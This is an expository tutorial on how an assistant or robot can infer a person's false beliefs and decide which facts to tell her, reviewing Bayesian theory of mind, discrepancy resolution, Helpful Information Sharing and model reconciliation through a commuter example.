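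Shvo and colleagues call the observer's model adequate if, for every candidate goal and every plan that fits the observations, the model correctly predicts whether the plan would reach the goal in the actor's actual beliefs. They prove that with an adequate model, a plan that reaches the actor's goal in her own beliefs never looks incoherent. So if such a plan does look incoherent, the observer's model must contain an error. The actor's behavior can also look coherent under a wrong model, so coherence doesn't show that the model is right.

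Alice's walk is an example of this. Walking gets her to work according to both her beliefs and the helper's, so her plan is neither ill-formed nor incoherent, and it gives the helper no reason to doubt its model of her.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Shvo and colleagues take the actor's beliefs as given and infer her goal. In Bayesian theory of mind, the observer infers both. "Theory of mind" is what psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. Chris Baker and colleagues developed the Bayesian approach, and Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025) adapted it for a robot in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* The observer assigns a prior probability to each combination of beliefs and desires, multiplies it by the probability of the observed behaviour given that combination, and rescales the products to sum to 1.

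Suppose the helper sees Alice read the bus timetable and then walk to work. It considers three explanations: she thinks line 2 is crowded, she likes walking, or she doesn't know that line 2 goes to her work. The priors and likelihoods below are illustrative.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of reading the timetable, then walking | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks line 2 is crowded | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
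| Likes walking | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Doesn't know that line 2 goes to her work | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The products add up to 0.39, and dividing each by 0.39 gives the posteriors. Someone who expects a crowded bus might well check the timetable, remember how crowded the buses get, and walk. Someone who likes walking has little reason to check. Someone who doesn't know the route might also check, but the timetable could have shown her where line 2 goes, and she might then have taken it.

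The helper can use these posteriors to decide whether speaking is worth the minute it takes. But how much should it trust them?

All the evidence here comes from the timetable. If the helper had only seen Alice walk, even every day for a year, the likelihood would have been about 1 under every explanation, and the posteriors would have equalled the priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

In general, an odd belief and an odd preference can produce the same behaviour, and a helper can't then distinguish them by watching. Suppose one Alice thinks line 2 is crowded, while another knows it has room but dislikes buses so much that a ride feels 25 minutes longer than it is. For the second Alice, line 2 feels like 45 minutes and walking feels like 40. Both of them walk, on the same days and by the same route. By Bayes' rule, the ratio between the posteriors of two explanations is the ratio between their priors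 multiplied by the ratio between their likelihoods. The likelihoods are equal here, so the relative odds the helper assigns to the two explanations stay the same however many walks it sees.

In a small example of this from Angelopoulos and colleagues, a model estimated whether a person wanted a robot to fetch a ball or a teddy bear first. Once only one toy was left, the robot's next move was the same under either preference, and the model's estimates for the two became nearly equal.

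The timetable does separate the explanations, but the result is only as reliable as the helper's guess about who reads timetables. People who like walking may check the buses in case it rains. If the likelihood of checking under that explanation is 0.6 instead of 0.1, the same observed behaviour gives it a posterior of 0.33 instead of 0.08, and the posterior for the crowded bus falls to 0.56.

Alice might also have planned badly. *A Review of Theory of Mind and Robotics* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2025) describes some Bayesian models that allow for this by treating people as planners with limited foresight. These models can infer a goal even from a plan that fails. This is more realistic, but it adds another possible explanation for the same walk. The review also notes that probabilistic models of this kind generalise poorly to situations they weren't trained on.

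### When to ask instead

The helper could wait for a situation in which the explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose Alice sees line 2 drive past half empty. She would probably start taking it if a false belief had kept her off it, and carry on walking if she likes to walk. However, her route may never cross the bus's, and asking her would be quicker.

Asking Alice makes most sense when the leading explanations fit her behaviour about equally well and call for different responses. If she is walking because she thinks line 2 is full, she needs to hear that it has room. If she doesn't know that line 2 goes to her work, she needs to hear that it does. If she likes walking, she may not need to hear anything. Asking makes less sense if the helper would do the same thing whatever she answered, or if she is about to make a mistake she can't undo.

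The wording of the question also matters. "Why don't you take line 2 to work?" tells her that line 2 goes to her work, so the question is already an informing action and may change the belief the helper was asking about. "Why do you walk?" doesn't tell her this. If she answers that the buses are always packed, the helper can compare this with what it knows about line 2, so her answer can reveal a false belief even if she doesn't know it is false. She may not want to discuss her panic disorder with an assistant, though, and then a polite "I like the exercise" would mislead it.

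A helper can also use what people say unprompted. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that infers a person's goal from her actions and instructions together. It uses a language model to estimate how likely she would be to give a particular instruction if she had a given plan. It then acts to minimise the expected cost of reaching her goal, so it can help while her goal is still uncertain. In two simulated domains, it was more accurate and more helpful than versions that ignored her words or took them literally. It also outperformed GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that newer models have since overtaken.

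### How people rated a belief-aware assistant

Shvo and McIlraith asked 40 people, aged 18 to 65, to read 12 short scenarios about Alice and her virtual assistant. An epistemic planner had generated the assistant's suggestions. In nine scenarios the assistant considered Alice's point of view when planning, and in the other three it assumed that she shared its model of the world. For each scenario, participants rated two statements on a five-point scale: that the assistant had successfully taken Alice's perspective, and that they would find the assistant helpful if they were Alice.

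Of the respondents, 87% agreed or strongly agreed that the belief-aware assistant took her perspective, and 82% that it was helpful. Its mean rating for perspective-taking was 4.21 on a five-point scale, against 1.72 for the assistant that ignored her beliefs, a large and statistically significant difference. Shvo and McIlraith report no such comparison for helpfulness.

The comparison was easy to win because the other assistant proposed plans that Alice would refuse. It sent her to the crowded bus and, in another scenario, down a dark, deserted street when she wanted to feel safe. Readers could see that these were bad suggestions without thinking about her beliefs. A harder comparison would use an assistant that respects her fear of crowds but assumes she knows line 2 has room. Its suggestion would look sensible, and the study doesn't show whether readers would have noticed that it failed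 to tell her about the room on line 2.

Participants also rated written stories about somebody else, so the study didn't measure whether correcting a participant's false belief changed how well they did. The assistant had Alice's beliefs and goal from the start, so the ratings don't show whether a helper could have worked them out.

### Robots that detect false beliefs

A robot in a room with people has an advantage over Alice's assistant, because it can often see how a false belief arises. Shvo, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, used this advantage with Pepper, a robot with a humanlike upper body. Pepper's software estimates from camera images where people are and which way they face, and from this it infers events such as someone entering a room or picking something up. It then updates its record of each person's beliefs based on what that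 person could have noticed.

In their kitchen scenario, Alice puts a bowl in cabinet 1 and leaves. Bob moves the bowl to cabinet 2. Alice comes back and takes out a can of soup. Pepper infers that she is making soup, since taking the can would be a wasted step if she were making coffee. It also infers that she will look for the bowl in cabinet 1, because she wasn't there when Bob moved it. So it tells her where the bowl is. In another scenario, Alice is in the room but has her back turned while Bob takes her phone charger.

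Shvo and colleagues showed people videos of three such scenarios. Viewers rated how well the robot recognised, predicted and adapted to people's thoughts, and how helpful it was. The robot that reasoned about beliefs scored higher than the comparison robot on all four scales in all three scenarios (p < .001 each time). The published statistics imply about 80 viewers, 39 of whom saw the belief-aware robot. They also imply that, for a random pair of viewers, one from each group, the one who saw the belief-aware robot would have given the higher rating 73 to 86% of the time, counting ties as half.

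The technical appendix to *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* describes how much of this the researchers staged. Pepper can't really handle objects, so they paused the recording to put a charger in its hand, and they closed a door for it. In the door scenario, a woman wants to share a secret without a third person overhearing. The researchers gave the program her goal instead of having it infer it from what she said. The belief reasoning did run in real time, but in simplified domains. As with the written scenarios, the ratings come from onlookers.

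Angelopoulos and colleagues gave people the false belief themselves. In an online simulation, 110 participants worked with a virtual robot to tidy away a ball and a teddy bear. They saw where the toys were, fog then covered the room, and the toys swapped places. Each participant chose which toy the robot should fetch first and met one of four robots:

| The robot took account of | What it did at the first toy |
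|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires | Said that somebody had apparently moved the toys, and asked whether to pick this one up or go to the other |
| Beliefs only | Said that somebody had apparently swapped the toys, and picked this one up |
| Desires only | Said it was picking up the object the participant had suggested |
| Neither | Went to the toy the participant had not chosen, and said it was picking up the object |

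Participants credited the robot that considered both beliefs and desires with more theory of mind than the robots that considered only desires or neither, but its score did not differ significantly from that of the beliefs-only robot. Scores for transparency, meaning how well participants could understand and predict the robot, followed the same pattern. Angelopoulos and colleagues had also expected the most transparent robot to be the most trusted, but the data did not confirm this. Trust differed significantly only between the beliefs-only robot and the one that considered neither.

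These results may reflect the effect of being told about the swap more than the effect of theory of mind. Only the two robots that considered beliefs mentioned the swap, and one of the four questions in the theory-of-mind score was how far the robot had helped participants understand changes in the environment. A robot that announced every swap to everybody without modelling their beliefs might have scored just as well. Angelopoulos and colleagues also collected ratings and did not test whether participants ended up with correct beliefs about the toys.

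Their model shows how a helper might check whether its message changed the person's belief. When the robot reports the swap and the person sends it to the other location, the model infers that she now believes the toys have moved. If she instead tells the robot to pick up the toy in front of it, even though she wanted the other one, the model infers that she still holds the false belief until she sees what the robot is carrying. The inform action in the bus domain has no such check.

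*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that estimates what a teammate believes from what she could have seen. The robot keeps one map of where it thinks the objects in a house are and another of where it thinks she believes they are. Whenever it sees her, it estimates which way she is facing from her hips and shoulders. It then fills in a likely path since it last saw her, works out which objects would have been in her view along the way, and updates the map of her beliefs.

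Kolb and colleagues test this in a simulated household where somebody comes home to find most objects in new places. They measure error as the average distance per object between two maps. In a preliminary run in which nothing had moved, the error stayed under 0.25 metres with the robot's own perception and was about 0.15 metres with perfect perception. They attribute this error to the simulator, so it is a floor for the method's error and little evidence of how well the robot tracks false beliefs. They also demonstrated the system on a real robot. To offer help, the robot lists the objects the person is wrong about, and a language model picks out those that matter for what she wants to do, such as washing the dishes.

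The method assumes that the robot starts with a correct map and that somebody tells it when objects enter or leave the house. It also assumes that the person notices and remembers everything in view, whereas real people overlook and forget things.

Where it works, though, this kind of evidence avoids the confusion between beliefs and preferences, because whether Alice has seen the inside of line 2 lately doesn't depend on whether she likes walking. If the helper knew that she hadn't been near the bus since it emptied out, it would have a reason to think she was mistaken, which it couldn't get from seeing her walk. It still wouldn't know what she had believed about the bus before, or whether a colleague had told her last week about the empty seats.

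## Choosing which facts to tell

Even with a good estimate of Alice's beliefs, the helper will know many things she doesn't, such as the fares, the timetable of every line and which roads are under repair. Telling her all of them could take longer than the walk. In the bus example, the modeller gave the planner only two informing actions to consider. In a larger domain, the helper needs a procedure for selecting facts.

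Researchers have proposed at least three ways to choose which facts to tell. Discrepancy resolution takes a plan and finds the facts that make the helper and the actor disagree about whether it will work. Helpful Information Sharing searches for the fewest facts that let the actor reach her goal. Model reconciliation searches for the fewest changes to a person's beliefs that make a given plan look best to her.

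### What a plan depends on

Discrepancy resolution comes from *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, where Shvo and colleagues also define the inform action. In their rescue scenario, Bob plans to walk from the hall to room A and pick up the medical kit there, but the robot helping him believes the kit is in room B.

A plan is valid if carrying it out from the current state would achieve the goal. To find out what this depends on, the helper uses regression. It works backwards through the plan and asks, before each action, what has to be true for the rest to succeed:

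1. At the end, Bob must be holding the kit.
2. Picking up the kit in room A achieves this if Bob and the kit are both in room A.
3. Walking from the hall to room A brings Bob there and leaves the kit where it is. So before he sets off, Bob must be in the hall and the kit must be in room A.

The result is the plan validity formula, the condition that must hold now for the plan to reach its goal. Shvo and colleagues write it as VAL(π, G), where π is the plan and G is the goal. For Bob's plan it is:

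VAL(π, G) = at(Bob, hall) ∧ at(kit, room A)

(∧ means "and".) The formula is about the present, so the helper can ask who believes it, as with any other statement. It also narrows down what might be worth mentioning, because only Bob's location and the kit's location matter to this plan, however much the helper knows about the building.

The helper perceives a discrepancy about a formula φ unless it thinks that it and Bob agree, either that φ is true or that φ is false:

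¬(B_Helper φ ∧ B_Helper B_Bob φ) ∧ ¬(B_Helper ¬φ ∧ B_Helper B_Bob ¬φ)

Here the helper believes that the plan will fail and that Bob believes it will work, so the validity formula is a discrepancy. It would also be a discrepancy if the helper thought Bob had no idea where the kit was, because their beliefs would still differ, even though they wouldn't contradict each other.

### Correcting the belief or changing the world

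The helper can correct Bob's belief by telling him that the kit isn't in room A, which takes one action. Or it can change the world to fit his belief by going to room B, picking up the kit, carrying it to room A and putting it down. This takes four actions, but Bob's plan then works without his having to find out that he was wrong.

Whether it makes sense to change the world depends on which of the two expects the plan to work:

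| The helper thinks the plan will | The actor thinks the plan will | Ways to reach agreement |
|---|---|---|
| work | work | They already agree |
| fail | work | Tell the actor that it will fail, or change the world so that it works |
| work | fail | Tell the actor that it will work, or change the world so that it fails |
| fail | fail | They already agree |

Bob's plan to go to room A belongs in the second row, where changing the world does help the agent. Alice's case belongs in the third row, because she thinks taking line 2 won't work. Changing the world to fit her belief would mean filling the bus with passengers.

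That would count as a solution, because the basic procedure requires only agreement. Shvo and colleagues give a similar example, in which a planning system tries to convince its user that a plan will work. The system could end the disagreement by ruining the plan, so they let the modeller add a constraint, for instance that the plan must still be valid at the end.

Without a constraint, the choice can be arbitrary. In one of Shvo and colleagues' test problems, Bob wants to tell a colleague a secret without another colleague in the next room overhearing. He thinks the door between the rooms is closed, but it is open. The helper could close the door, which would make his plan work, or tell him it is open, which would stop him. Each option takes one action. In the paper's technical appendix, Shvo and colleagues report that the planner chose whichever action came first in the domain file. Bob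 would surely prefer that the helper close the door, but his preference isn't part of the goal.

Across all the test domains, the planner resolved the discrepancy by communicating in 74% of problems. Shvo and colleagues attribute this to how they built the domains, where informing somebody usually takes one action and moving an object takes several. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often telling is the better choice outside these domains.

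Repairing one agent's plan can also break another's. If Mary were on her way to room B for the same kit, moving the kit to room A would help Bob but make her plan fail. Shvo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a constraint that protects the other agents' plans.

### From a refuted plan to a better one

Since refuting Bob's plan doesn't give him another, the helper also needs to compute the validity formula for a plan that would work, such as walking to room B and picking up the kit there:

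at(Bob, hall) ∧ at(kit, room B)

The helper believes this, but Bob doesn't, because he thinks the kit is in room A. Telling him that it is in room B resolves the discrepancy and gives him a plan. In their experiments, Shvo and colleagues run the procedure on both plans, but each run takes a single plan as input, so someone or something else has to find the better one.

It usually takes less information to refute a plan than to convince the actor that it will work. When the formula is a list of conditions joined by "and", one false condition shows the actor that the plan will fail, but she has to believe every condition to accept it. So the facts to tell her are the conditions that the helper believes and she doesn't. If Alice thought that line 2 was crowded and that it no longer stopped near her home, the helper would have to correct both beliefs before she would take it.

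In the bus example, Alice and the helper agree that walking will get her to work, so the helper has to apply the procedure to ride(2) instead. The belief precondition causes a complication there. Regression turns every precondition of ride(2) into part of the formula, so with the belief clause the result is:

at(Alice, home) ∧ room(2) ∧ B_Alice room(2)

The helper knows that the last condition is false, so both it and Alice believe that the plan will fail as things stand. Because they agree, the procedure ends with Alice still walking. To avoid this, the modeller should compute the formula from the physical preconditions alone, which gives at(Alice, home) ∧ room(2). The helper believes this formula and Alice doesn't, so their remaining disagreement is about line 2.

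The planner stores "the kit is in room A" and "the kit is in room B" as separate beliefs. If the helper tells Bob that the kit is in room B, the planner adds that belief but doesn't delete his old belief that it is in room A. It therefore predicts that Bob will think the kit is in both rooms and that either plan will work. In reality, Bob would know that the kit can be in only one place. The modeller can write this constraint into the effect of the inform action, or the helper can tell Bob both that the kit is in room B and that it isn't in room A.

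The procedure also assumes that the helper and the actor agree about what each action requires and does. They therefore share one validity formula and can disagree only about whether it is true. This rules out the case where Alice doesn't know that line 2 goes to her work, because her mistake is about the effect of riding the bus. Shvo and colleagues suggest computing different formulas for different agents, but they leave this for later work.

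### Testing it on people

Shvo and colleagues tested whether remarks from their planner help people make and predict plans. They asked 40 people, recruited online, to imagine that they were on an emergency response team and needed a medical kit from the supply tent. They gave participants the wrong location for the tent, then asked which of the base's four ends they would go to. Nobody chose correctly. A virtual assistant then told them where the tent was, in a sentence generated from the planner's inform action, and all 40 chose correctly.

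In a second scenario, after sending a message, participants had to predict where a teammate would go for the kit. They didn't know that the teammate's communication device was broken. Once the assistant told them, correct predictions rose from 5% to 95% (p < .001). The technical appendix gives the initial figure once as 5% and once as zero participants, but the difference is too small to matter.

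The researchers had planted the false beliefs, so the low starting scores were part of the design. Participants also had little reason to hold on to a location they had just read. Alice, however, might have believed for years that line 2 is crowded, perhaps after a frightening ride on it, and one sentence might not change her mind.

The result for the broken device is more informative because the assistant didn't say where the teammate would go. Participants had to work out that the message wouldn't arrive and what the teammate would do without it. Nearly all of them did, which suggests that a helper can leave people to draw a short chain of conclusions. But in both scenarios the assistant had only one relevant fact to tell. Testing how well it chooses facts would require comparing it with an assistant that told people more, or something else.

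### The fewest facts that let the actor reach her goal

Discrepancy resolution needs a plan to start from. In *Helpful Information Sharing for Partially Informed Planning Agents*, Keren, Wies and Bernardini (2023) instead search simultaneously for the plan and the facts to tell. They also call their agents the actor and the helper. One of their motivating examples is a team of underwater robots that can exchange very little data and so need to know which messages are essential.

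The actor in their model takes an action only if it can be carried out in every state of the world that the actor considers possible, so it may be unable to use a plan that would work. The aim of Helpful Information Sharing is to find the smallest set of facts Δ that closes this gap:

minimise |Δ| such that, if Π_e(P) ≠ ∅, then Π_poe(P + Δ) ≠ ∅

P is the actor's planning problem, and P + Δ is the same problem after the helper has revealed the facts in Δ. Π_e is the set of plans that would reach the goal in the real world, Π_poe is the set of plans that the actor, with its partial information, can be sure will reach it, and ∅ is the empty set. In words, if any plan would work, the actor must end up with at least one that it knows will work.

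Keren and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room divided into a grid. Some cells contain obstacles it could get stuck on. Its sensor can detect an obstacle in a neighbouring cell but can't identify which cell. When the sensor goes off, the robot moves on only if it can deduce that the next cell is free. Otherwise it turns back. In the example, it tries every path and gives up, although a safe route exists.

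The helper can solve this by revealing that two cells, A4 and D5, are free. At A3 the robot senses an obstacle, which is at B3, but the robot can't rule out that it is at A4. Telling the robot that A3 is free would be pointless, because it can deduce this from a neighboring cell when its sensor detects no obstacle. The most useful facts are those that the actor needs and won't find out for itself.

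#### Turning the search into an ordinary plan

The helper could try every single fact, then every pair, and so on, checking each time whether the actor now has a plan. This soon becomes slow. Keren and colleagues instead translate the problem into classical planning, the basic kind in which the planner knows the whole state and every action has a predictable result. The translation works as follows:

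1. It replaces each fact with two new ones, "the actor knows that this is true" and "the actor knows that this is false". If neither holds, the actor doesn't know.
2. It rewrites each physical action so that the actor must know that the preconditions hold.
3. It adds inference actions, through which the actor draws conclusions from rules that always hold.
4. It adds assumption actions for facts that the actor's sensors will confirm along the way. The helper allows only assumptions that it knows to be true.
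5. It adds a telling action for each fact that the helper can share. Before this action the actor doesn't know the fact, and afterwards it does.

A standard planner then finds the lowest-cost plan, and the helper picks out the telling actions in it. To minimize the number of these actions, Keren and colleagues set the cost of telling one fact higher than the combined cost of all the other actions. The planner will therefore return a plan with a long detour if that avoids telling one more fact. They describe this as a computational device, not a measure of the actual cost of speaking.

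They tested the translation on seven domains with at least 100 problems each. In Logistics, a package-delivery benchmark, it solved every problem within the time and memory limits, while searching through sets of facts solved 54%. On the Logistics problems that both methods solved, the translation took 0.29 seconds on average and the search took 37 seconds. The search did better in two domains, Wumpus and Trail. The translated problem sometimes ran out of memory when the helper had very many facts to choose from.

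Keren and colleagues also counted how many facts the helper had to tell. In Logistics, the actor needed an average of 1.84 facts to have a plan it could be sure of, and 4.17 to have an optimal one. In the other six domains, an optimal plan required few or no extra facts on average. The two averages were equal in four of those domains and differed by about 0.2 in the other two.

The helper can sometimes say less if the actor accepts some risk. In an escape-room puzzle, the helper did not necessarily know enough to guarantee success. It had to give 2.79 clues on average when the actor relied on one unconfirmed assumption, and 1.5 when the actor relied on three. In four of the seven domains, however, allowing more assumptions made no difference.

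#### Why Alice would hear nothing

The basic version of Helpful Information Sharing suits an actor who has no plan they can be sure of. Alice already has one, which is to walk, so the smallest sufficient set of facts is empty and she would still walk.

Asking for the fastest trip can have the opposite fault. Suppose for now that Alice merely doesn't know whether line 2 has room, and can't check from home, and that a shortcut to the stop would save her 1 minute. Explaining the shortcut takes two facts, and telling each fact takes 1 minute, as before.

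| What the helper minimises | Facts told | Minutes telling | Minutes travelling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts needed for some trip that works | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Facts needed for the fastest trip | 3 | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| Total minutes | 1 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Alice would want the last row. The translation can produce it if the modeller sets each action's cost to the minutes it takes, instead of giving telling a very high cost. The plan then includes telling her a fact only if doing so saves more time than it takes.

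However, Keren and colleagues assume that the actor always considers the actual state possible, and Alice in the running example does not, because she is mistaken and not just ignorant. Their helper can tell the actor a fact only if the actor knows neither that it is true nor that it is false. Alice is certain that line 2 is crowded, so she counts as knowing that it has no room, and the helper has no action for telling her otherwise.

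One could change the telling action so that it also deletes the opposite belief, as the planner of Shvo and colleagues does. But false beliefs also undermine the method in another way. A plan that works in every state the actor considers possible is guaranteed to work in reality only if the actual state is one of them. Otherwise, the actor can be sure of a plan that will fail, like the Alice who sat on the uptown bus expecting to arrive downtown. Helpful Information Sharing would find that she already had a plan and would leave her there. For a mistaken actor, the helper must also check that the plan works according to the helper's own beliefs.

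### The fewest changes that make a given plan look best

Model reconciliation grew out of research on how robots and planning systems can explain what they do. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticise earlier systems for explaining a plan only in terms of the system's own model, and call this a "soliloquy". A person with different beliefs about the task may still find the plan odd. The researchers suggest telling her about the differences between her model and the system's that make the plan look odd.

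Their example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it can move safely. Tucking its arm also makes it crouch. To carry a block to another place, Fetch picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about these requirements thinks the robot could pick up the block and go, so tucking the arm looks like a wasted step. Telling the person only that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain it.

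An explanation in this sense is a set of changes to the person's model, each of which brings it closer to the robot's. It is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the changed model:

C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂)

Here π* is the robot's plan, M̂ is the person's model after the changes, C(π*, M̂) is the cost of the plan in that model, and C*(M̂) is the cost of the cheapest plan in it. When the two costs are equal, no other plan looks cheaper to the person than the robot's. A model includes the initial state, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and costs of actions, and any of these can be changed.

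To find the shortest complete explanation, the program starts from the person's model and tries single changes, then pairs, and so on until the plan becomes optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues also considered a quicker method, which lists only the differences that concern the actions in the plan. The list can include details the person doesn't need. It can also leave a false belief about another action uncorrected, so a different plan may still look better to her.

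#### Short explanations and lasting ones

The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose she has heard that Fetch must tuck its arm before it moves, and later finds out that it must also crouch. She still doesn't know that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch, so she now expects it to do both, and its plan looks wrong again. A more durable explanation would have included the facts that moving requires crouching and that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. Once she knows both, she will still see the plan as optimal whatever else she learns about the robot's model.

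Chakraborti and colleagues compared the lengths of the two kinds of explanation with the total number of differences between the models:

| Domain | Differences between the models | Shortest explanation | Shortest lasting explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld (stacking blocks) | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Rover (planetary exploration) | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

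In BlocksWorld and Rover, the program could leave out at least half of the differences between the robot's model and the person's, but in Logistics it had to mention nearly all of them. The researchers made the person's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's, so we can't tell from these figures how much explanation a real person would need.

The shortest explanation may not be the best one to give. According to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), there can be several shortest explanations, and users value some more than others although they are equivalent in theory. An explanation's length also depends on how the modeller divides information into facts, since "Line 2 has room and stops outside your office" could count as one fact or two.

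Some explanation always exists, because the robot can list every difference. Finding the shortest is much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (2022) proves that deciding whether an explanation of a given length exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers generally believe to be harder than NP. A program can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem in NP, but checking a proposed explanation means showing that no better plan exists in the changed model, which is itself hard. When Chakraborti and colleagues increased the number of differences in BlocksWorld from 3 to 10, the search time on their slowest problem rose from under 20 seconds to nearly two hours.

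The basic version also assumes that the robot knows the person's model. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, extend it to cases where the robot is unsure of that model, and *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) represents the uncertainty as a probability distribution over what the person might believe. In the last section's timetable example, the probability was 0.77 that Alice thinks line 2 is crowded and 0.15 that she doesn't know it goes to her work. Telling her only that line 2 has room would address the first possibility, while also telling her that it goes to her work would address both, which have a combined probability of 0.92.

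### Justifying the helper's plan and enabling the actor's

In model reconciliation, the robot explains its own plan. Sreedharan and colleagues begin with the question "Why plan π?" and answer it by changing the person's model of the robot. In one of their examples, a robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on the original floor plan. The robot takes a route that is blocked on the commander's map, so it tells the commander that the way is now clear. It doesn't need to mention that rubble has closed the route the commander expected. If the commander remains unconvinced, the robot can still take its route.

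Alice's helper can't ride the bus for her, so nobody carries out the plan unless she accepts it. The relevant model is therefore the belief model she uses to make her own plans, not her model of the helper.

Requiring the plan to be optimal in Alice's belief model is useful. Suppose Alice normally takes line 1, which usually has room, and doesn't know that it is crowded today. She also wrongly believes that line 2 is crowded. The helper wants her to take line 2. Discrepancy resolution for that plan would produce only the remark that line 2 has room. Alice would then accept that line 2 works, but she would still go to line 1, because she thinks it takes 15 minutes instead of 20. Model reconciliation would add the remark that line 1 is crowded, because without it line 2 isn't the best plan in her model. The two remarks take 2 minutes and the ride takes 20, so she gets to work in 22 minutes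 and avoids a wasted trip to the line 1 stop.

So even when a plan is executable in the actor's model, she can still choose another that she mistakenly prefers. Sreedharan and colleagues also discuss a narrower question, "Why not a different plan?", where the explanation only has to show that the plan is better than one alternative the person names. If this Alice named walking, she would agree that line 2 is faster but still take line 1.

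Model reconciliation can also correct beliefs about actions. If Alice doesn't know that line 2 goes to her work, her model is missing an effect of riding it, and the helper can supply that effect as one of the changes. Discrepancy resolution and Helpful Information Sharing can't do this in their basic forms, because the first assumes shared action rules and the second reveals only facts about the state.

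*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) presents a logical version of the method that comes closer to what Alice needs. An agent's knowledge entails a conclusion that a person's knowledge doesn't, and a program looks for a part of the agent's knowledge that would lead the person to the same conclusion. That conclusion could be the validity formula for taking line 2 instead of the claim that the agent's plan is optimal, and the program would then look for the facts Alice needs to accept the formula.

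#### Whose model should change

Model reconciliation is dangerous when the helper's model is wrong. In the sympathetic helper's model, anybody can board a crowded bus, so line 1 is best. In Alice's model, boarding requires that the bus have room. The smallest change to her model that makes line 1 optimal is to delete that precondition, so the procedure would have the helper tell Alice, in effect, that she can board a crowded bus.

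The procedure treats a difference between the models as an error in the person's model. This is reasonable for Fetch, since its engineers know better than a bystander how its arm works. But Alice knows better than the helper what she can bear. Although Sreedharan and colleagues say that the robot's model need not be the truth and that the robot might have to update it in a longer dialogue, the basic procedure changes only the person's model. A helper that uses it should therefore let it change Alice's beliefs about buses, but not the parts of her model that describe her abilities and preferences.

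Chakraborti and colleagues defend leaving some facts out by pointing out that doctors explain less to patients than to other doctors. A selection of true facts can still mislead, as a later section explains, and requiring the plan to look best doesn't prevent this.

### A rule for choosing among them

The choice of procedure depends on whose plan is at issue and what is wrong with it:

| Situation | Procedure |
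|---|---|
| The actor is about to follow a plan that the helper expects to fail | Discrepancy resolution for that plan. If the helper can't make the plan work, it should repeat the procedure for one that will. |
| The actor is ignorant but not mistaken, has no plan that she can be sure of, and can receive only a few messages | Helpful Information Sharing |
| Somebody wants to know why the helper is doing what it does | Model reconciliation |
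| The actor has a plan that works, but a false belief keeps her from a better one | Regression for the better plan, followed by model reconciliation's test of whether it is now the best plan in her model |

Alice is in the last situation, and none of the three procedures was designed for it. The helper can combine parts of them:

1. Find the best plan, using its own beliefs about the buses and Alice's actual abilities and preferences, and counting the time it takes to tell her things.
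2. Regress her goal through the physical steps of this plan, and list the conditions that the helper believes and she doesn't.
3. Add these to its model of her beliefs, and plan as she would.
4. If she would still choose another plan, look for the belief that makes it attractive. If the belief is false, add the correction to the list, check that the plan is still worth the extra time, and go back to step 3.

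In the original example, the helper finds line 2 and lists one condition, that it has room. If Alice believed this, her own best plan would be to take line 2, so the helper needs to tell her only that the line has room. Suppose instead that she would still walk, and the helper can find no false belief behind her choice. Perhaps she likes the walk, in which case the helper is wrong about what is best for her and has no belief of hers to correct.

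## Deciding whether and when to speak

The helper can now work out which facts would lead Alice to take line 2, but it isn't certain that she lacks them. She may walk because she likes walking, and a message takes up her time whether or not it changes anything. So before it speaks, the helper should compare how much she can expect to gain from the message with the time she would spend listening.

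### The value of informing

For a message m, this comparison is

V(m) = E[C(π₀) − C(πₘ)] − c(m)

Here π₀ is the plan Alice would follow if she heard nothing, and πₘ is the plan she would follow after hearing m. C is the cost of a plan to Alice, by her own reckoning, and c(m) is the cost of the message, including the interruption. E is the expected value, the probability-weighted average over everything the helper is unsure about. If V(m) is positive, speaking is better than staying silent.

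The helper predicts both plans from Alice's beliefs, because she will be choosing between them. It then uses its own beliefs about the buses to work out what each plan would actually cost her.

After seeing Alice read the timetable and walk, the helper had three explanations, with probabilities of 0.77, 0.08 and 0.15. We assume that exactly one of them is true, that line 2 certainly has room, that Alice believes what she hears, that each fact takes 1 minute to tell her, and that interrupting her does no other harm. The results below use the unrounded probabilities.

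| Why she walks | Probability | Minutes saved if told that line 2 has room | Minutes saved if also told that it goes to her work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks line 2 is crowded | 0.77 | 20 | 20 |
| Likes walking | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't know that line 2 goes to her work | 0.15 | 0 | 20 |
| Expected saving | | 15.4 | 18.5 |
| Time spent telling her | | 1 | 2 |
| **Value of informing** | | **14.4** | **16.5** |

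She probably doesn't need the second fact, but it is still worth including, because telling her takes one minute and has a 15% chance of saving 20 minutes. With these times, telling her a fact is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1 in 20 chance of getting her onto the bus.

Errors in the helper's estimate of Alice's beliefs are therefore fairly unlikely to change the decision. Even if the probability that she thinks the bus is crowded were 0.56, the lower figure calculated earlier, telling her that line 2 has room would still be worth about 10 minutes. Interrupting her would have to be very disruptive for silence to be the better choice.

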